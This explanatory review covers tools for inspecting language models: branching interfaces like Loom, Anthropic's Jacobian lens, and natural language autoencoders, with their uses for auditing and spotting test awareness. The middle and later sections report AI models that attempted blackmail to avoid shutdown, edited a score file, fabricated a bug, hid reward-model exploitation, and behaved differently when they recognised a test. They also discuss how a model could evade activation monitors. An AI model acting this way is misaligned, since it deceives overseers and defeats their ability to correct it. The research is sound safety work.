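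In *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen researchers who work with language models describe how hard it is to get this overview. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE that draws many answers to the same prompt as paths through one graph. The paths merge where answers use the same or similar words and split where they differ. When the prompt asked for a made-up historical figure, most answers named the person Elara, which a user who saw only one answer might take for a fresh invention. When it asked for a Greek god or goddess, the model kept answering Zeus, even at settings meant to make its output more random.

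A reader of a merged graph may follow the start of one answer into the end of another and read a sentence the model never wrote. GROVE reduces this risk by drawing each answer as a continuous line and keeping the original texts alongside the graph.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments. They asked people recruited online to imagine that they were designing monsters and places for a fantasy game:

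| Task | More accurate display | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two sets of answers is more varied | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answering questions about one set of 20 answers | List | 6 percentage points |
| Finding specific differences between two sets | List | 10 percentage points |

The graph helped people see the overall spread, but they did better on details by reading. Most liked the idea of having both. The first two results leave out people who ran out of time on one of the displays, including 18 of the 44 in the second experiment. Reif and colleagues think the graph works best for short answers with a similar structure, so the results may not carry over to Loom's long, sprawling trees.

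*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) applies branching to code, where one wrong token can break a program. The tool colours each token by the probability the model gave it and lists the most likely alternatives. In one example, the user replaces "return" with "print" in a sorting function written by a small model. The model continues from there, and the tool keeps both versions side by side. This could help a programmer find the points where the model nearly wrote something else. But a common bug can be very probable, so high probability doesn't mean the code is right. Esmaeili presents no user study, and the tool needs data about a model's workings that many commercial services don't provide.

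The samples and probabilities are accurate evidence of what the model might write, but they don't show why. A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. Kees and janus suggested adding signals from inside the model to Loom, such as how early in its layers its prediction settles on a word. This would bring Loom closer to the tools that read activations directly.

### Branches in everyday chat

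Ordinary users also want branches, mostly to keep their work in order. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use language models intensively at work. Seven had trouble trying an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation, and one compared their chat to "a graveyard of half-finished ideas". The researchers then built a chat program that maps a conversation's branches and gave it to 24 people for five days. The participants still did most of their work in the chat and used the map to find and compare earlier ideas. Some hardly adopted it, and people had trouble telling which earlier messages a branch still included.

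Branching can also improve the model's answers by keeping abandoned ideas out of its input. In *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), branched conversations scored better than linear ones in 20 of 30 programming scenarios, the same in nine and slightly worse in one. The gains were largest where the linear conversation mixed two conflicting designs. But the linear conversations included 18 messages that the researchers added to distract the model, so the test favoured branching.

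### Keeping the person in charge

Kees and janus say that their plan might not help enough and could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. They compare the second risk to improving a missile. Better aim helps up to a point, but the easiest way to hit the target is to put a computer in the missile and let it steer. Similarly, people who build cyborg tools will be tempted to record how users steer and train a model to do it for them. The tools could also help anyone trying to make AI more powerful, which Kees and janus consider the weakest part of their plan. They suggest keeping the best tools private and abandoning the project if necessary, but admit that more useful tools will be harder to contain.

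They also warn that the person might lose control, and that nobody has a precise way to tell. A commenter called this the most fundamental objection to cyborgism. Reynolds and McDonell saw a mild version of the problem among the five people who tested their writing tool. When generating text was easy and changing it was hard, users became passive and relied almost entirely on what the model wrote. The remedy was to make text easier to edit, move and merge.

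Immersion can make it harder to stay detached from the text. A commenter who had built a similar system recalled no longer feeling a barrier between the generated text and their own thoughts, being hurt by what characters said, and losing sleep. janus recognized the danger but found that seeing several continuations at once helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was.

That defence works only if the continuations lean towards different conclusions. If all eight lean towards the same one, the user can reject them but has no alternative to choose, so careful selection won't correct the bias. The user may even feel that the conclusion was their own. Researchers could measure this by secretly biasing a model and checking whether Loom users end up agreeing with it more often than people who read a single answer from it.

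### The person as the bottleneck

Several commenters objected that the person will hold the model back, which was also niplav's objection to a merge. They cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a model instantly does a fraction p of the work, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if the model does 90%. An agent that needs a person for only 1% of the work could be 100 times as fast. One commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%.

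Another commenter accepted that agents working alone would eventually outperform human-steered AI, but replied that nobody knows how far human-steered AI can go before then, so tools that keep people involved for as long as possible are worth building. A third noted that the bottleneck also limits the damage, because a system that has to wait for a person can't run out of control at machine speed. Kees and janus hoped that people with these tools would do kinds of thinking that neither a person nor a model could do alone. Amdahl's law doesn't rule that out, since it only describes how fast a fixed job gets done.

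The objection is strong where speed decides who wins and the result is easy to check, as with much computer code. It is weaker in research where judging an idea takes as long as producing it. Someone still has to read the agent's work, and if reading takes most of the time, the agent's speed advantage shrinks. Loom users check the text as it is written, so they can drop a bad line of thought after one paragraph instead of finding it in a finished report.

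### After agents became normal

AI companies have since taken the route that Kees and janus argued against. People now commonly use agents to carry out whole tasks, and most use models extensively trained to follow instructions. Loom-like programs have adapted, and *textile*, a newer one, works with models such as Claude and Gemini. But a tree offers little choice if every continuation names the heroine Elara, so the shift away from base models has probably made the method less useful as well as less popular.

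Few people seem to have adopted Loom or cyborgism. *Loom* (celeste, 2023), a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, had 6,302 downloads in total and nine in the latest week counted. Yearly reviews of AI safety linked to the original cyborgism post in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but nearly two-thirds of the posts and comments that link to it date from the year it came out.

The main evidence that cyborgism works is janus's own account, which describes more modest benefits than the proposal does. janus used GPT-3 intensively for only about six months and says that it was not "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, partly because the model was too weak. GPT-3 did suggest ideas, sometimes months before a collaborator proposed the same ones. Reynolds and McDonell's five testers wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom, but this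 evidence concerns fiction and comes from people who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

janus makes a better case for Loom as a way of learning how models behave. By janus's account, hours of daily use led to an explanation in 2020 of why models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, two years before most researchers recognized it. Someone who has read thousands of alternative continuations may well notice when a model starts to behave oddly, and supervisors of AI agents need that skill too.

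## Listing the words a model is disposed to say: the Jacobian lens

Loom users learn how a model behaves by reading many of its possible outputs, but a model also computes things that it never writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets supervisors check it for mistakes or bad intentions, but this text can leave out important steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that had to do a sum with a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

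A model's account of its reasoning can also be wrong. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite an earlier study of how a language model adds numbers. When researchers asked the model to explain its method, its explanation had little to do with what it had computed.

Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too long for the model to do silently. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it must write something down and read it back. But a short plan may fit into a single pass through the layers and never appear in the text, so supervisors need to read the activations to find it.

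### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an activation dates from 2020. The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that converts a model's final residual-stream vector into token scores, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.)

The logit lens works well in late layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector near the end already resembles the final one. Earlier layers represent the same concepts with different directions, so applying W_U there doesn't recover the right words. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The logit lens shows both words in the later layers, but in earlier layers it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

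One remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. As a result, the readout predicts the answer without showing how the model reached it. On the same question, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, and "Mars" barely appears.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on how small changes in an activation affect the model's final vectors. A slight change to one number in an activation passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at the same token position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect, so a single slope describes how strongly each number in the activation influences each number in the final vector. The table of these slopes is called a Jacobian matrix. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, it has about 16.8 million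 entries.

The slopes differ from one text to another. In a recipe, the concept "lemon" may push the model towards "juice", and in a car review towards "faulty". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the matrix over token positions and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is an activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the final vector at the same or a later position, and E means the average. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word at some point. The researchers compute J once for each layer. They can then read any activation h from that layer with

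softmax(W_U · norm(J h)).

Multiplying h by J estimates the activation's average effect on the final layer. "Norm" rescales the result, as the model does before its last step, and W_U turns it into a score for each token. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tool displays the tokens with the highest numbers in descending order.

A made-up model with two numbers per activation and a two-word vocabulary shows what J contributes. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "dog" and the second is the score for "cat". The logit lens reads activations from earlier layers the same way, so it scores "dog" higher for a middle-layer activation of (3, 1). Suppose that, on average, the later layers turn each unit of the first number into 0.1 units of "dog" and 0.9 of "cat", and each unit of the second into 0.8 of "dog" and 0.1 of "cat". The J-lens then gives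 "dog" a score of 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 and "cat" a score of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Without the rescaling step, softmax turns these scores into 15% for "dog" and 85% for "cat". The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves the activation unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew an unstated intermediate step. The J-lens found these steps most reliably on all six. On questions with several steps, ablating the directions it identified also changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating those from the other two lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the layers, but this is not a drawback here because anyone can see the next token by running the model.

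### Reading the viewer

The researchers read the results in an interactive viewer. Its main table has a column for each token of the text and a row for each of 25 evenly spaced layers. Each cell shows the top word on the list, and selecting a position or layer shows the longer lists. The user can also pin a word to see how its rank changes across the table.

In one example, the prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model outputs only the count. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's word lists are mostly noise. In the middle layers, they include "counting" and, as the count goes on, "halfway" and "done", neither of which appears in the prompt or the output. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the token the model is about to write replaces these words.

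For a 500-token answer, the top ten words in every cell of the viewer come to 125,000 words. Reading them all would take four to six hours at Zheng and Meister's estimate of reading speed, so the user has to decide where to look and may miss something important in a cell they never open.

### A small part of each activation

The J-lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a sum of enough of these directions can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as only those activations that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum, so it shows how much of the activation a few directions can explain.

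They chose 25 because that is typically how many directions are active above chance. Together, these directions account for at most 10% of the variance in activations (how much activations differ from one case to another). An unordered list of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 could carry about 340 bits, 20 times as much as one sampled token. The true figure must be lower because the words overlap in meaning. For example, after the model had read only "shark", the list also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

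Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model can report what is in this small part of the activation, control it on request, reason with it and use it for many different tasks, while routine processing mostly bypasses it. Their main evidence comes from swaps, in which they measure how much of each of two J-lens directions an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" would then have 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider".

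**Report.** The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model named soccer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", it named rugby. This alone isn't surprising, because the method selects directions that affect what the model says. A better test used representations of concepts that the researchers had found without the lens. They split each one into its J-space part and the rest, scaled both to the same size and tried the swap with each. They later did the same with questions that require an unstated intermediate step:

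| Swap succeeds when | J-space part | The rest | The rest, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new item is among the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer changes to fit the new intermediate step | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and about 10–15% in the second. The last column shows that most of the other part's effect depended on later layers putting the concept back into the J-space.

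**Control.** The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The evidence for deliberate control is weaker than these examples suggest, because mentioning a concept in the prompt had almost the same effect as an instruction to concentrate on it. Instructions were better at suppressing a concept. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant kept it well below the level produced by a mention, but telling the model not to think about the concept hardly helped.

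**Reasoning.** To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The swap might have worked only because the "ant" direction contained some "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

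**Flexible use.** Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China" in four questions, which changed the model's answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The full experiment also covered months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked best with countries (42 of 48 trials) and never with numbers (0 of 48). Models may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

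The swaps changed the model's answers to questions about a passage but not how it continued the passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, when they replaced character counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, the model reported that a 46-character line had 65 characters, but it still broke lines in the right place when it continued the text.

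Finally, the researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the strongest version of the ablation, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

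Anthropic says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, but that depends on how recall is tested. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer choices, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a task uses automatic or flexible processing.

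### When a model recognizes a test

Supervisors often test models in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the staging may behave better than it otherwise would. In one such test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened to blackmail him.

The lens showed "leverage" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared near the start. To test whether recognising the scenario as fake affected the model's behaviour, the researchers ablated the directions for 28 words and fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "testing". The model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of 180 runs without the ablation and 3% of 180 runs with it. It attempted blackmail in none of the runs without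 the ablation and 13 of the runs with it.

The unaltered model usually mentioned the recognition in its written reasoning, so the experiment's contribution is to show that the recognition was partly responsible for the good behaviour. It wasn't the main reason, because the model still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of the ablated runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing 28 words might also impair the model in ways that have nothing to do with tests, so ablating a set of unrelated words would be a useful comparison.

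In other cases too, the lens showed something missing from the model's text. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another session, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word suggesting deception. These examples were selected, so they show what the lens can detect but not how often it would miss something.

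The researchers also tested models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become untrustworthy in general. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in its J-space at the start of the response, but almost absent from a normal model's. Another had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when it was asked what 17 times 23 is, though the logit lens showed neither word.

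In both cases, the researchers knew what the model was hiding and counted the words that fitted it. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice "bias" among two dozen words, most of them innocuous.

Searching automatically for particular words lets researchers check many more transcripts, but false alarms become a problem. Gurnee and colleagues scored about 800 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts by how prominent "fictional" and "simulation" were in the lens's output, then compared the scores with the verdicts of a separate tool that looks for unspoken recognition of a test. A randomly chosen position that the tool had flagged scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85% of the time. That is useful, but the tool had flagged only 198 of some 94,000 positions in the full set, so if the lens wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, it would raise about 940 false alarms.

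Training can also target the J-space. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles and trained it only on these reflections. It then behaved more honestly in tests where nobody asked it to reflect. In a test where it summarized work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the ethical words that the training had added to its J-space raised the score to 0.22.

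This is strong evidence that the words in the J-space influence behaviour. It also suggests a risk for monitoring, because a model trained until its J-space looked honest might learn to avoid the telltale words without becoming more honest. This is less of a concern for the reflection training, which didn't reward the model for what the lens showed.

### What a list of words leaves out

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Blackmail", "leverage" and "threat" might mean that the model is considering blackmail, or only that it recognizes an email as an invitation to commit it. A supervisor might respond differently to the two. The swaps and ablations help because they show what a concept does, but someone has to run a separate experiment for each question.

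The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find directions for about 12,700 common words, averaging the activations at points where each word would come next. Using these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. This version handles longer words much better, but like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

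Nobody knows why the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The model may not yet have formed concepts it could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them so far from the output. One experiment favours the first explanation. The researchers fed the model a mixture of two country names and measured its activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the lens also starts to produce readable words, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

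Using a linear average has two limitations. The slopes describe small changes, and averaging them discards connections that hold only in particular contexts. In an extreme case, if a concept pushed the model towards a word in half of all texts and equally strongly away from it in the other half, its average effect would be zero and the lens would miss it. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts in the later layers, and don't know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognize.

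The lens's most serious gap for safety is behaviour that has become automatic. A model that has practised something harmful often enough might do it without using the J-space, just as Sonnet 4.5 continued in Spanish after the swap. An empty readout therefore doesn't prove that the model is doing nothing harmful, and Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring on its own.

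They also tested how well an AI agent could use the lens to audit transcripts by having it judge 18 claims about what a model had represented internally in six transcripts. It did about as well as an agent using natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into sentences, in four of the transcripts and worse in the other two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoders had indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start, but the lens showed nothing specifically Russian until the user mentioned vodka. The lens may have been right, because the answers counted as correct in this test came from the autoencoders, which gave them an advantage.

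### The comparison with consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in Bernard Baars's theory of the human brain. In this theory, many specialized systems work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The researchers found signs of broadcasting in the model too. The parts of a layer that process each position separately amplify J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A few attention heads, which move information between positions, specialize in passing these directions on. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's success rate at reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, but its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions.

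Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They doubted at first that the J-space's capacity was small enough, because people can hold only three or four items in mind. Further experiments showed that the 25 active directions usually represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between the model and people. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in one direction. Claude also has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations.

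Their support carries weight because they know the theory well, but they also have a stake in its success. They exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the experiments they suggested, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first draft of the commentary.

Four philosophers and researchers who study AI consciousness are more cautious. Their response is part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which collects the reviews that Anthropic invited. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims:

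- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single, unified stream.
- The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with separate specialized modules that all receive the same information.

They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. For the third, they point out that the paper doesn't demonstrate separate modules. They mainly object that the J-lens picks out directions with large effects on what the model says. Such directions would probably be unusually influential inside the model even if they worked through unrelated mechanisms, so their influence doesn't prove that they belong to one system. It would be more convincing if the same attention heads accurately carried nearly everything in the J-space.

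None of the experiments shows that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic doubts that any experiment could settle the matter. When the researchers ablated part of the J-space, the model described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. But it did the same when describing how someone else felt on opening a letter, so the ablation seems to affect descriptions of experience in general. Butlin and colleagues still consider the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the inner workings of language models, though they remain very uncertain whether these models have experiences.

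For someone who only wants to read a model's activations, it matters more whether the lens works for other researchers than whether the J-space deserves the name "workspace". Anthropic has released the code, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone try the lens on models whose weights are public. The third invited reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on one such model. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself. The results on blackmail and fabricated data therefore still depend on Anthropic's own measurements.

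## Translating activations into sentences: natural language autoencoders

The Jacobian lens lists words but doesn't show how they relate, as a sentence could. In May 2026, Anthropic released a tool that writes a short description of what an activation contains. Anyone can read the description, but it is hard to tell whether it is true.

### Features, graphs and questions

Earlier tools need experts to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than readability, so a person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label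 can predict when a feature is active and still be wrong, because it may describe something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature contributing to the answer "Austin". To check this, they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the graph because the test could have contradicted it. But each graph takes a lot of expert work, and researchers need a second, more readable network to draw one, which may not work the same way as the original.

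Anyone can browse features and graphs for open models on the website Neuronpedia, but they still have to work out what they mean. Other researchers therefore trained language models to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in, using methods such as LatentQA and activation oracles. This training requires examples to which researchers already know the answer, and a question can hint at its answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may be only a plausible guess prompted by the question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could do well on a common test of such methods without access to the activations.

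### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

1. The target model, which stays frozen throughout, processes a text. The researchers take one activation, h, from a chosen layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
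2. The verbalizer, an adapted copy of the model, receives h in its prompt where a token would normally go. It writes an explanation, z, consisting of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads z and produces a vector, AR(z).
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring AR(z) closer to h.

The quantity to minimize is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

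L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

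FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. Suppose guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructions have a squared error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be in English or to make sense. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled even as the score rose. So before the main training, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these descriptions. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

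### Editing a planned rhyme

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether the model was using this plan, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different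 layer.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and repeated the procedure. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The result is fragile, since the behaviour doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld also doubt the researchers' conclusion that the explanation captured a belief. The added vector might work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised.

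The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from the case where an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The researchers saw the same pattern with four other languages. They guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

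Opus 4.6 may recognize a safety test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail test, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but an explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another language model judged whether each explanation indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with that model's judgments 97% of the time.

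Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, gives these rates:

| Transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Real chats on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned its suspicions. But the percentages don't measure how strongly it believed it was being tested, because a transcript counted if even one of its 50 explanations showed awareness of a test. If each explanation independently had only a 0.6% chance of doing so, 26% of transcripts would still count. The judge also accepted explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format", although recognizing a well-known set of problems is different from suspecting a trap.

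The low rate in real chats suggests that most of the signs aren't random noise. The researchers also tried to change the model's belief. The signs became more common when they added a direction associated with being tested to its activations, and rarer when they subtracted it. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The signs became rarer or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

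These experiments show that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that it could be a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format, rather than a belief about being tested. Such a response would change in the same way as a belief when researchers rewrite the prompt. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the explanations indicated awareness, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The rates also don't show whether awareness affected what the model did, which the Jacobian-lens researchers tested by ablating it.

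### Looking for a hidden motive

In an auditing game, an investigator tries to find what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Here the model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained partly on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers during training. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

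Without access to the training data, auditors won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA explanations that connected it to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea behind them.

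This is a clear improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. It also had help that would be missing from a real audit, because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases but didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. That seems fair, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

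Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the advantage depends on withholding the training data. When auditors could search the documents the model had first learned from, they found the fake study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. In a real case, there may be no such document to find. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a simpler problem, with models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and fed the difference to an NLA, which revealed the word for most of the models.

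### Does a good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

Reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to recover an activation, not whether each statement in the explanation is true. Similarly, "the doctor in the green coat" can lead you to the right person at a party even if she is a dentist.

Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation that occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". An explanation might mention these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to recover the activation. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly change the reconstruction score. Unlike reconstruction, the Dallas experiment tested a prediction about what the model would do after a change, so it could have exposed a false explanation.

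Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 40 conversations, he gave the reconstructor the real explanation and eight explanations of other conversations. The real one produced a vector closer to the true activation in all 320 comparisons. He then compared each real explanation with versions in which another model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The real explanation produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This part of the test used only 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with chance.

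The reconstructor's vectors already differ from the true activations by an average of 22 degrees. Denamganaï measured how much various changes to the text add to this error:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| The explanation with one false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| A light paraphrase with every claim preserved | 1.78 degrees |
| The explanation of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

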